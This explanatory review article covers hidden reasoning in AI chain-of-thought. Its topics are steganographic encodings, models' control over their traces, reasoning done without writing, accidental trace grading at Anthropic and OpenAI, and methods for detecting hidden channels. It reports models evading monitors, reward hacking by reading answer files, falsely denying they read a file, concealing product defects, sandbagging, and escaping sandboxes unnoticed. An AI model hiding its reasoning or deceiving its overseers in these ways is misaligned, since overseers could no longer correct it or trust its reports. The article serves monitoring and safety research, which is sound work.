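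This is the paper's most worrying result. It shows that an ordinary kind of reward can lead a model to reason inside innocent-looking text because the reasoning helps. But the prompt had already described the encoding, so the model only had to discover that hidden notes were useful. Skaf and colleagues found that inventing a code was the difficult part, even when the code did not have to look innocent.

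Agents' transcripts also contain many arbitrary choices. Schulz and colleagues give variable names as an example, and want monitors to examine such choices closely. The coding agent that tampers with its tests also chooses the order in which it reads files and how it words its comments. These choices are less regular than a list of packings, and the experiments do not show whether a model could use them as easily.

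### Hidden reasoning in first letters

All but one of the disguised encodings that Schulz and colleagues supplied change only the surface of the visible text, not its meaning. In *NEST*, Karpov (2026) tested an encoding that affects the wording, because the first letters of the sentences have to spell out the hidden work.

He adjusted the difficulty of the problems for each model, so that it solved nearly all of them with open working and failed most of them when it had to answer at once. Hidden reasoning counted as a success only if it met four conditions on the same problem:

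- The hidden answer was correct.
- A monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not notice anything.
- The model failed when it answered at once.
- The model also failed when it first wrote 400 periods.

The row of periods in the last condition carries no information, but the network performs some computation for each period, and this extra computation can be enough to solve a problem. If periods work as well as hidden text, the content of the hidden text isn't helping.

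Karpov tested whether five models from the Claude and GPT families could hide their reasoning on arithmetic, equations and mazes. No model succeeded more than 11% of the time on any type of problem, and most success rates were zero. Some models ignored the instruction to hide their reasoning, some refused, and some wrote text that looked encoded but contained no message.

Writing periods generally worked better than hidden reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems only after writing periods and none only by hidden reasoning. The two methods were closest for GPT-5.4-mini, which solved 14 problems only after writing periods and 11 only by hidden reasoning. Trying to hide the work apparently took up effort that the models could have put into solving the problem.

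Messaging was again much easier. Karpov gave 34 models a sequence of numbers to hide in an answer to an everyday question, such as whether to drink coffee before breakfast. Claude Opus 4.5 hid eight single digits correctly every time, and the monitor could not detect them. Numbers with several digits were harder to hide. In a mixed set, Opus 4.5 got 79% of the numbers right when the sequence had eight digits in total but 12% when it had fifty, and no model got a whole sequence of sixteen or more digits right.

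The earlier paper *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski and colleagues, 2025) had suggested that models could do a little more. Its best result for hidden reasoning, according to Schulz and colleagues, was a model that tracked a two-state value through a few updates. Schulz and colleagues tried to replicate this result and concluded that the small benefit probably did not come from steganographic reasoning. They agree with Zolkowski and colleagues that frontier models can hide messages.

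### From small models to leading ones

In some respects, these tests make hiding easier than it would be in practice. The researchers told the models exactly what to do or trained them to do it, and the hidden calculations were far simpler than a plan for sabotage. A model that fails under those conditions probably won't succeed by accident. Schulz and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on models' ability to hide reasoning, though they give two reasons the bound could be too low.

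Easier encodings may exist. The packing task shows how much the choice of encoding matters, and an equally convenient encoding that worked in any text would overturn the general result. Schulz and colleagues consider such an encoding unlikely because models that could design their own did not find one.

Schulz and colleagues also used their strongest methods on weaker models. They applied reinforcement learning to small and midsized models and supervised training mostly to small ones, and only prompted the leading models. When only some models learned the skill in a given setting, they tended to be the more capable ones. GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models to succeed at the packing task by prompting, and the 397-billion-parameter model succeeded where the 35-billion-parameter one failed. The run that stalled at 69% is therefore a poor guide to what the same training would do to a leading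 model. Size alone is not enough, since the 975-billion-parameter Inkling had made almost no progress on the running total when its run ended. Schulz and colleagues could not afford larger runs and invite the safety teams at leading developers to try them.

Refusals make the leading models look less capable than they are. Claude models refused to hide anything so often that Schulz and colleagues included them only in the packing task, and Claude Opus 4.7 returned empty answers in Karpov's tests. GPT-4.1 was better at hiding sequences than the newer GPT-5 models, which refused more often. In 6 of 644 trials, GPT-5.2 refused to hide anything but then partly complied.

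A model's refusal to write hidden text helps protect against users who ask for it. Refusal offers less protection against a trace penalty, because training reinforces whatever the monitor misses without ever instructing the model to hide anything.

Models also seem to be getting better at hiding messages. Averaged over sequences of all lengths, accuracy rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 55% for Claude Opus 4.5. Schulz and colleagues ran their prompting experiments about two months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so the experiments do not cover the model that has caused the most concern about monitoring.

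### Control over the words of a trace

A model that wanted to mislead a monitor would need some control over its reasoning trace, an ability that Schulz and colleagues deliberately left out. OpenAI's March 2026 post *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes a test of this control called CoT-Control. Each of the test's more than 13,000 tasks combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as to avoid certain keywords, write only in lowercase, or end every sentence with a given word.

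The 13 models tested were bad at this. The worst followed the instruction in 0.1% of its traces, and no leading model did so in more than 15.4%. The models seemed to interpret the instruction correctly, because their traces often included statements that they were breaking the rule, followed by further violations.

The researchers tried to raise these rates. Telling models that someone was monitoring their traces helped slightly. An automated search for better prompts found some that worked on the instructions used in the search but worked poorly on new kinds.

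Larger models controlled their reasoning better, though size helped less among the largest models. Control got worse the longer a model reasoned, and reinforcement learning also reduced it. In one run that trained a 7-billion-parameter model on math, the rate of successful control fell by more than a factor of ten.

These results are reassuring about the risk that a model will hide something from its trace on its own in the middle of a task. To leave out a plan to tamper with tests, the coding agent would have to avoid mentioning the tests, and models apparently have trouble avoiding a keyword even when instructed to.

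These results are much less reassuring about a trace penalty. A penalized model doesn't need to deliberately control its wording, because training changes the network until the unwanted words become unlikely. Skaf and colleagues' arithmetic model stopped writing asterisks without being told to. OpenAI likewise warns that direct training pressure on traces could make them harder to monitor even while models have little deliberate control over them.

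Models' low control over their reasoning traces may not last, either. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, OpenAI, November 2026) follows models from pretraining onward and finds that reinforcement learning can increase this control, as can training on text written by other models. The decline reported in March conflicts with this finding, but it came from one small model trained on math, so the effect may depend on what the training rewards. Developers can't count on ordinary reinforcement learning to keep control low.

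On December 2, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before their release, published a report on how well these models can be monitored. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news story about the report, recent models are better than earlier ones at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still have difficulty doing so over traces of tens of thousands of words. The institute tested only cases where models were explicitly told to leave content out, and gave no figures for how often they do so in ordinary use.

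### Reasoning without writing anything

A model that can do a task without writing out its reasoning doesn't need to encode that reasoning to hide it. Korbak and colleagues argued that a model capable of serious harm, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, would probably rely on long reasoning that has to pass through its trace. If models can do more without written reasoning, that argument applies to fewer harmful tasks.

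AISI measured this by giving models math problems to solve without written working. It rated each problem by how long a strong math-competition student would need to solve it. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while no model AISI had tested before got beyond about 6 minutes.

Both times are estimates, and they don't translate directly into steps of reasoning. A student may spend most of the 40 minutes looking for an idea that a model recalls at once, and a transformer can do many calculations in parallel that a student has to do one at a time. A model that is good at math problems may not be as good at planning sabotage. Even so, a nearly sevenfold increase is large, and a person could think up many ways of cheating at a coding task in much less than 40 minutes.

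The increase also affects what an agent would learn from a trace penalty. In the harder version of the invented example, omitting the reasoning from the trace would earn more than encoding it once the agent's silent cheating succeeded more than 66% of the time, rather than 35%. A code would then be less likely, but only because less of the agent's reasoning would be in the trace.

### Why silent reasoning is improving

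Pachocki and colleagues found that silent reasoning improves as a base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average log probability of the actual next token)

A model that always gives the actual next token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one half lowers the perplexity to 2. Pretraining consists of lowering this number, so developers who build better base models are likely to get models that can do more reasoning without writing it out.

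The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) adds further evidence for the link, finding a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and what the finished models can do without a reasoning trace. draganover calls on all leading developers to publish this relationship for their models, as OpenAI has done.

This suggests that traces may not stay informative even if nobody penalizes them. Avoiding a penalty removes one reason for a model to hide its reasoning, but the model may still come to rely on the trace less. Pachocki and colleagues acknowledge that silent reasoning and control over the trace are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

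They also found that some changes in network design improve silent reasoning, a question that had already caused an argument about Astra. Shortly before Astra's release, The Information reported that the model uses a looped design, in which the network repeatedly passes its internal state through the same layers before producing a token. Each extra loop adds dependent steps between one written word and the next. Constantin (2026) recounts in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers thought the new model did less of its reasoning in visible text, while Pachocki warned against a race to build models that can't be monitored. He had helped write the position paper in which Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure and report how well monitors can follow their models.

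In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026), the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka discusses whether the loops are to blame. According to the summary that introduces a Chinese translation, 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, he thinks they are not, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and goes back over its work less often, so its traces get shorter whatever its design. He compares two versions of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6. Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, but nobody concludes from this that Sol is harder to interpret.

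Raschka's explanation could account for short traces, but AISI later tested models without letting them write any working, so the number of detours in their usual traces didn't matter. Astra still solved much harder problems than its predecessors. The loops are not necessarily the reason. If Astra's depth is as close to GPT-4's as Pachocki has said, much of the improvement may come from better use of a similar number of steps, which would fit the link with perplexity.

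Whatever the cause, Raschka notes that OpenAI concedes in Astra's system card, its report on the model's safety tests, that monitorability got worse. Guan and colleagues found that longer traces are typically easier to monitor, so short ones can contribute to this even when they accurately reflect the model's reasoning.

### What outside testers found

AISI had expected some of this. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026) drew on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts to assess how oversight of AI was likely to change, and warned that its foundations would probably erode without intervention. The technical report of December 2, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), compares that forecast with AISI's tests of new models. It concludes that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than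 expected. The accompanying post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026), stresses that developers can't yet guarantee that models will behave as intended, and cites an incident during AISI's own testing.

If the trace becomes less informative, a monitor has to rely more on what the model does. AISI also tested a monitor that saw only a model's actions while the model tried to escape a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can reach. In the most weakly protected sandbox, according to 凤凰网科技, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm. For earlier models, the figure was below 15%.

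The test used a prerelease version of Mythos with its safeguards turned off, which refused to try in 64% of the runs. It escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs, including the refusals. A newer model, which the institute identifies only by the code name DERWENT, escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts. The monitor did much better when escaping was complicated, and it caught nearly every case that required the most complex actions.

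## Have released models been trained under this pressure?

In most experiments so far, researchers penalized reasoning traces on purpose. Developers of leading models generally try not to base rewards on traces, but training has still put pressure on released models' traces. Some of this pressure comes from scoring answers, and some came from mistakes that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026.

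### How a penalty on answers reaches the trace

A model uses the same weights to write its trace and its answer, so training that makes a word less likely in the answer tends to make it less likely in the trace too. The answer also depends on the trace, which is a second way that training on the answer can spill over into the trace.

Suppose the coding agent has to finish with a summary for the user, and loses 1 point whenever the summary mentions tampering with the tests. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the summary mentions tampering 60% of the time when the agent has planned it in the trace, and 10% of the time when it has tampered without writing a plan. Writing the plan then lowers the agent's score by 0.5 points on average, so training makes written plans less likely even though nobody scored the trace.

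One group of researchers looked for this effect in Qwen3-4B. In their first task, the model was told which objects had set off a detector and had to work out whether a new object would too. It reasoned in its trace, then gave an answer and a brief explanation. The researchers penalized the word "detector" only in the explanation. Results varied from run to run, but in some runs the word disappeared completely from the trace as well, even though the puzzle was about a detector.

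Their second task used the Largest Island puzzle, in which the model has to find the size of the largest connected region in a grid. The researchers added a random number to the correct answer so that no honest solution could pass. The model could run commands on a computer where one file contained both the checking program and the expected answer. To pass, it had to cheat by reading the answer from that file or altering the program.

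This time the researchers penalized the phrase "ground truth", the file's name for the answer, whenever it appeared in the model's output. The phrase almost vanished from the traces too. The model still read the answer from the file and passed as often as a model trained without the penalty.

A model can easily avoid a single phrase, so the researchers also tried using a language model as a judge. The judge penalized any mention of reading the checking code, but it couldn't see the trace or the commands. Over training, the trained model mentioned reading the code less often in both its output and its trace. In most attempts, its output claimed that it couldn't read the file, even though its command in the same turn read it. Models trained without the penalty did not make this false claim.

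The judge's penalty lowered the pass rate by 11 percentage points in runs of 10,000 attempts, possibly because this kind of hiding makes the task harder, but longer training may reverse some of that drop. In one run of 40,000 attempts, the model reached a pass rate of 87%, compared with an average of 82.6% in the shorter runs, and it still rarely mentioned the checking code in its trace.

The researchers got these results with little effort. Both banned phrases were the first they tried, and they adjusted the judge's instructions only a few times. Skaf and colleagues needed a carefully shaped reward, and several of their designs failed before their model invented a code. This difference makes sense if spillover mostly leads to omission rather than encoding.

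Training can make reasoning less legible without any reward. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B on made-up documents. The first documents taught it to conceal product defects from customers. Later ones described a monitor that reads reasoning traces and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor found it reasoning about concealment. None of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning, but the model began to write less openly about its strategy. When a product had a defect, the model denied it 55.6% of the time, and the monitor caught only 39.5% of those denials.

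Released models also learn from public text, some of which discusses monitors like this one. Ordinary training data contains far less such discussion than the experiment used, so the effect on released models could be much weaker.

### A separate network for the trace

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has proposed using two networks to prevent spillover. The "mind" writes the trace, and the "face" reads it and writes the answer. A penalty that trains the face to avoid certain words then does not change the mind's weights.

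The researchers tried a simplified version of this on the detector puzzle, training the two networks together. The mind kept using the word "detector" in some runs but not others, and the results varied widely. The researchers consider this some evidence for the idea.

If the mind and the face are separate networks, they share no weights, but the face's answer still depends on what the mind writes. If the mind's reward includes the penalty on that answer, the mind can raise its reward by leaving out anything that would prompt the face to use a forbidden word. Another proposal is to give the trace and the answer different vocabularies, so that banning a word in one would have less effect on the other.

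### Anthropic's exposed traces

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed an error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview. In about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task), the code that computed the reward had access to the reasoning trace. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

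This is not the same as penalizing the trace in 8% of episodes, because a program that only runs unit tests ignores any trace it receives. But in some cases the reward code included preference models, which are trained to judge how good a response is. A preference model may give a lower score to an attempt with ugly reasoning even if nobody asked it to consider the reasoning.

The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The April document gives no percentage for either, although later accounts applied the 8% figure to all three models.

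*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes two earlier, similar mistakes by Anthropic. Training exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning traces, apparently because Anthropic had not been clear about whether it wanted to avoid this. In Opus 4.6, a separate technical error exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples, most of them near the end of training.

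Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, revised the numbers and added newer models. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes these estimates:

| Model | Share of episodes with an exposed trace |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

These figures are lower bounds. Anthropic says it previously believed almost all the leaks were gone, but then found more. The new estimate for Mythos Preview is below the 8% reported in April, possibly because it counts only episodes used to update the model. Anthropic aims to bring the share below 0.1% with new controls, according to the investment site Webull.

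### Could an audit have caught the error?

Redwood Research suggests that someone could have found the error by reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received, provided that this person knew traces weren't supposed to be there. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that 100 random examples include none of them is

0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0002

or about 1 in 4,000. Redwood estimates that noticing the problem when it first arose in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours of one person's time.

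The August figures make that look too optimistic, at least for Opus 4.6. With 0.2% of episodes affected, a sample of 100 episodes would miss the error about 82% of the time. A sample would need about 1,500 episodes to have a 95% chance of including an affected one.

Redwood's other proposal works better for rare errors because a program can do it. The program takes recorded attempts, changes only the trace, and recomputes the reward. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, something in the reward code is reading the trace. Redwood thinks that in a couple of weeks, one person could have set up a fairly reliable process for catching faulty tasks before training.

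### What happened to Claude's reasoning

In April, Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. One test found no sign of a code. When the company replaced the model's reasoning on math problems with a paraphrase, the model solved the problems just as well. Any benefit from the reasoning therefore didn't depend on its exact wording, at least on math problems.

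Another test, SHADE-Arena, gives a model an ordinary task and a secret side task that it must complete without alerting a monitor. In transcripts with long reasoning traces, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls this a modest but notable increase in the model's ability to control what it writes in its trace, and thinks it plausible that the exposed traces affected this kind of ability. thezvi reports that by August the company believed the exposure had substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, though it saw no evidence that the model's reasoning had become less faithful.

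If the exposure caused the change, omitting the side task from the reasoning is a better explanation than encoding it. A model can complete a simple side task without writing about it, and this wouldn't affect whether its math reasoning survives paraphrasing. But Mythos Preview was much more capable than its predecessors, and larger models tend to control their traces better, so the SHADE-Arena result alone can't show what caused the improvement.

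The newer Mythos 5 had a smaller share of exposed episodes. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whose summary is reproduced in *claude fable 5*, describes Mythos 5's reasoning text as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models. Something other than the exposed episodes may have made the text harder to interpret.

Anthropic also describes an indirect source of pressure. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned to imitate transcripts from earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some of the earliest models in that chain had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A habit of writing clean traces could therefore pass from one model to the next, even if no reward code had access to the later models' traces. thezvi argues that, for the same reason, the accidental exposure permanently reduces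 how far anyone can rely on the traces of future Claude models.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that indirect pressure has mattered more than the accidents. He guesses that Claude models write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its trace and its output and sometimes reasons in the output. Training that makes the output look good would then make the trace look better too, as in the spillover experiments. Greenblatt thinks this mostly makes the model less likely to write out thoughts it doesn't need to write, and does little to improve its silent reasoning.

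### How OpenAI looked for damage

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' traces out of the reward. OpenAI then built a system to automatically detect when traces enter the reward, ran it on past training runs, and found that the company had made the same mistake. In May 2026 it disclosed that graders, language models whose scores feed into the reward, had been able to read the traces in some training runs for several GPT-5-series models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader that could read the traces scored 1.5% of the attempts.

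OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft of its findings, and Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes and assesses the evidence. OpenAI first checked whether seeing the trace had changed the graders' scores by comparing a grader that could see the trace with one that could not. The two agreed about as often as a pair of graders that could not see the trace but had slightly different instructions.

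OpenAI then measured monitorability during the affected parts of training, using the score that Guan and colleagues developed. The score stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated GPT-5.4 Instant's training without exposing the traces, and the score was no different. It did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI has released code for computing the score and part of the test suite, so outsiders can repeat some of these measurements, but it withheld tests that use private or restricted data.

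Finally, OpenAI deliberately graded traces in experiments to see how much grading it takes to change them. The traces did not change substantially in the respects it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. In all but one of these experiments, OpenAI graded more samples than the accident had affected in any released model.

### What a null result can rule out

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion that the accident probably did little harm. It estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying these models. The evidence makes a large effect unlikely, because it should have shown up in the graders' scores or the monitorability score.

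Both measurements could have missed a small or narrow effect. Redwood gives an example in which GPT-5.4 Thinking mentions a misaligned goal, such as gaining power, in one in a thousand of the affected traces, and the grader lowers the reward only for those traces. This would happen in 15 of every million training attempts (Redwood's figure is ten times too high because of an arithmetic error). The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing its traces in any other way. The monitorability score would not change, because it measures other behaviors.

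Testers would have trouble noticing that such a rare remark had disappeared, because they would have to read about 3,000 traces beforehand to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. Redwood thinks OpenAI's staff may have read enough traces to rule this out, but OpenAI has published no evidence that they did. OpenAI told Redwood that it considers the example unlikely, but couldn't share its reasons.

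In a second example, the grader usually ignores the trace but changes its score by one point out of ten in 1% of cases. Graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time anyway, so OpenAI's comparison could not reliably detect a difference this small. Redwood expects such an effect would probably lower the monitorability score if it became dangerous.

Whether such weak pressure matters depends on how much training there was. OpenAI treats this as commercially sensitive, so Redwood had to guess. If the whole run used ten trillion tokens, the grader saw the trace in 1.5% of them, and the trace affected its score in 1% of those cases, the pressure reached

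10¹³ × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1.5 billion tokens

By comparison, the spillover runs on Qwen3-4B lasted 10,000 attempts, which would be only 100 million tokens even at 10,000 tokens per attempt. Redwood thinks the affected part of OpenAI's training could be larger than almost any experiment on how quickly training damages monitorability. The calculation assumes that weak pressure on many attempts has the same effect as strong pressure on proportionally fewer, and Redwood knows of no strong evidence for or against this.

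OpenAI's deliberate grading experiments partly answer this concern, since most of them graded more samples than were graded in the accident. But training may change some properties of a trace faster than others, and how confident the reasoning sounds is very different from whether it occasionally mentions a misaligned goal. Redwood wants OpenAI to repeat the experiments with properties more like mentioning a misaligned goal.

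Redwood estimates about a 3% chance that the accident led the models to suppress such remarks. Even if it did, a monitor would probably catch a model that tried to do something harmful, because the model would still write out the reasoning it needed for the attempt. Developers would mainly lose evidence about the model's goals. They would have less warning that something had gone wrong, and might train later models on the cleaned-up traces.

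Accepting the result also depends on trusting OpenAI. Redwood was comfortable with OpenAI's conclusion assuming the missing details would support it, and somewhat less comfortable relying only on the published evidence. Redwood did not find the post convincing assuming OpenAI had chosen its evidence to reassure people. However, OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing.

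Redwood also warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on accidental grading. It thinks spillover and imitation of older models could easily have affected these traces more, and a company could fix every grading error without addressing either.

### The odd words in OpenAI's traces

Some traces from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model released in 2025, look much more like a code than anything in Claude's traces. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in a paper on training models not to scheme, found that o3 overused certain words and used them strangely. "Overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. Other overused words included "disclaim", "illusions", "marinade" and "parted". The model also sometimes got stuck repeating itself, and in one trace it wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times in a row.

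o3 used these words more often when answering difficult science questions than in tests of scheming, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were a code for hiding bad behavior. Researchers have argued online about where the words came from, but neither side claims that o3 invented them to evade a monitor.

One researcher on the paper thinks that ordinary reinforcement learning gradually gave some words new meanings that were useful to the model, and that the long repetitions came later, when safety training had the model imitate example reasoning. On this view, words will drift in meaning whenever developers reward only results and do nothing to prevent it. A monitor could then lose track of a model's reasoning even though nobody had penalized the trace.

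Skeptics see the odd words as a quirk of how OpenAI trained o3. They point out that many other companies' models, including some more capable than o3, write traces in mostly ordinary language. It is also hard to see what a model could compute by writing one phrase 14 times.

R1-Zero should be a useful test because DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of good reasoning. Its traces mixed languages and were hard to read, which supports the idea that meanings drift by default. But the skeptics find even R1-Zero much easier to follow than o3.

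The two sides also disagree about what clean traces show. If drift is the default, a model that reasons in tidy, polite English has probably been under some pressure to do so, and the researcher from the paper's team suspects this of both Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5-series models. The skeptics object that this theory can explain any result, because its supporters count strange traces as evidence for drift and attribute clean ones to pressure that outsiders can't observe.

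Anthropic's disclosures show that Claude was under some such pressure, but not that the pressure made its traces readable. A grader that sees the traces but has no instructions about them may have little effect on their style. Training on traces can also make them less readable, contrary to what developers expect, as happened after OpenAI trained o3 to imitate examples.

Strange words can be useful in a model's reasoning without being a secret code. In some cases, a model whose reasoning contains illegible passages recovers its performance when researchers paraphrase those passages. This suggests that the model needs the meaning of the passages but not their exact wording, and that a reader who can paraphrase them can understand that meaning.

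## How can a hidden channel in a reasoning trace be detected?

o3's strange vocabulary may not be a code at all, while in the packing task of Schulz and colleagues, ordinary-looking text carried a whole hidden calculation. Odd text is therefore a poor guide. Anwar and colleagues, in their decision-theoretic paper, make this objection to monitors that score how illegible or suspicious a trace looks. More reliable tests examine what the trace does, starting with what happens to the answer when somebody changes it.

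### Deleting the trace

The simplest change is to remove the trace. An overseer runs the model on the same problems twice, once with reasoning and once with instructions to answer immediately. Accuracy in the second run is the no-trace baseline. If the model solves 90% of the problems with a trace and 85% without one, the trace adds only 5 percentage points, even if its contents look odd.

Schulz and colleagues count a calculation as hidden reasoning only if accuracy rises above this baseline. Accuracy must have room to rise, so they measured the benefit on the shell game.

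A model can read its trace without needing it. In *The Illusion of Test-Time Reasoning in Multimodal Retrieval*, Lee (2026) ran a deletion test on five open models that reason in writing before turning a query into an embedding, a list of numbers that a search system can compare with others. The reasoning improved the results only slightly. The improvement was statistically significant for three models, and for only two after Lee corrected an offset that the embeddings shared. Replacing the reasoning with a short text gave better results than keeping it.

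Deleting a trace can also make it look more necessary than it is. A model that has always reasoned before answering may do badly when it has to answer immediately because it hasn't practiced doing so. Writing any text also gives the network extra computation, which is why Karpov compared hidden reasoning with rows of periods. Even a large drop in accuracy shows only that the trace helps, which is also true of a trace with no hidden channel.

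### Altering one step

An overseer can find out which parts of a trace matter by changing one of them and letting the model continue. Suppose a model adds 3, 4, 5 and 2, writing the running totals 3, 7, 12 and 14. The overseer stops it after the second total and changes the 7 to an 8. If the model relies on the written total, it will continue with 13 and answer 15. If it keeps count internally, it will answer 14.

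Editing the trace can also expose a code that the overseer can't read. If swapping one unexplained symbol for another changes the answer in a consistent way, the symbol carries information that the model uses. When Skaf and colleagues swapped symbols in their coin model's reasoning, its accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%.

However, a fall in accuracy does not by itself show that the altered symbol carried information. The model would probably never have written the altered trace, and continuing from it may cause errors for other reasons. For example, the model might treat the alteration as a mistake and start again, or it might write nonsense.

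The wrong answers help to separate these cases. Suppose the overseer changes the written total to 15 in 100 runs, and the model still gives the correct answer, 14, in 30 of them. Accuracy is 30% regardless of how the 70 wrong answers are distributed. If 60 of them are 15, the model was mostly following the written total. If they are scattered, the change mostly disrupted its reasoning. A control also helps, such as an equally large change to a part of the trace that shouldn't affect the answer.

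An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because a model that normally reads its notes may be able to redo a short calculation internally when a note looks wrong. The test can therefore miss a channel that the model ordinarily uses.

### Effects that come from chance

Models give different answers to the same problem from one run to the next, so a change in the results may be an accident. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, explain how this misled one of OpenAI's own tests. Their interventions alter the problem, for example by adding a hint, and leave the trace alone, but anyone who alters traces faces the same difficulty. They run the model 30 times on the original problem and 30 times on the altered one, then calculate

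effect = share showing the behavior after the change − share showing it before

If the behavior occurs half the time in both versions, the true effect is zero, but the measured effect will typically be about 13 percentage points above or below zero. OpenAI's original method kept every problem with a positive measured effect, so it would keep about half of them even if the intervention did nothing.

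A stricter rule keeps only effects more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. About 2.5% of problems with no real effect still pass by chance, and each appears to have an effect of roughly 25 points or more, because smaller effects are filtered out. Guan and colleagues avoid this exaggeration by using 60% of the runs to choose the problems and the other 40% to measure the effect, so chance results in the first group don't carry over to the second.

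The correction removed an apparent loss of monitorability. During a large training run, the hint mostly stopped having any effect, and many supposed cases of sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) were ordinary mistakes. This made the monitor seem to get worse at noticing sandbagging. Under the new rule, too few problems qualified after about step 600 for OpenAI to report a score. Without this rule, an analyst could easily have concluded that the model was learning to hide its reasoning.

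### Paraphrasing

A paraphrase should keep the meaning of a trace while destroying any code in its exact wording. To test for such a code, the overseer has another model reword the trace, returns it to the original model, and checks whether that model still gets the right answer. In an early example from Karpov's survey of the field, researchers in 2023 paraphrased between 20% and 100% of the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model and saw no sign of hidden reasoning. Anthropic's test of Mythos Preview on math problems had the same result.

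Paraphrasing works best against codes in spelling, formatting or the choice between synonyms. It can miss a code that uses the content of the text. In the packing task, the hidden values determined which items the model tried to pack, and a faithful paraphrase would have to keep those items. A careless paraphrase may also drop a legitimate step and lower accuracy, which could be mistaken for evidence of a code.

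Anthropic has also used a more elaborate version to look for codes that a model might have learned during reinforcement learning. It paraphrases the trained model's traces, then trains one copy of the base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If the first copy performs better, something in the original wording may have helped.

Anwar and colleagues doubt that either outcome means much. The two copies might perform equally well because the base model failed to learn a real code from a limited number of examples. The copy trained on paraphrases might do worse just because paraphrases are harder to learn from. Roger, who devised the method, acknowledged both kinds of problem. Even so, as of April 2026, Anwar and colleagues knew of no other leading developer that had publicly reported tests to rule out encoded reasoning.

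### The usefulness gap

Anwar and colleagues propose comparing how much a reasoning trace helps two readers, one that can decode it and one that cannot. The first is the model that wrote the trace, and the second is a trusted model of similar ability, which they call the sentinel. Both answer the same question with and without the trace, and neither may write any reasoning of its own.

benefit = accuracy with the trace − accuracy without it

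usefulness gap = writer's benefit − sentinel's benefit

relative gap = usefulness gap ÷ writer's benefit

The paper calls this the steganographic gap, and its definition works with any measure of success in place of accuracy. Strictly, each accuracy should be the highest that a reader of that kind could achieve.

Suppose the question is whether the coding agent will tamper with its tests, and the readers do as follows:

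| Reader | Accuracy without the trace | Accuracy with the trace | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own model | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| The sentinel | 55% | 65% | 10 points |

The usefulness gap is 30 points and the relative gap is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75, so the sentinel misses three quarters of the benefit it could have gained from the trace. In the coin experiment with four codewords, the writer gained 52 points and a sentinel that could decode two of the words gained 37, so the relative gap was 1 − 37/52, or 0.29.

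Anwar and colleagues checked the measure by letting one model read its own plain traces while giving the sentinel a version with a varying share of the words in Rot13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. The relative gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words in cipher to 1 with all of them.

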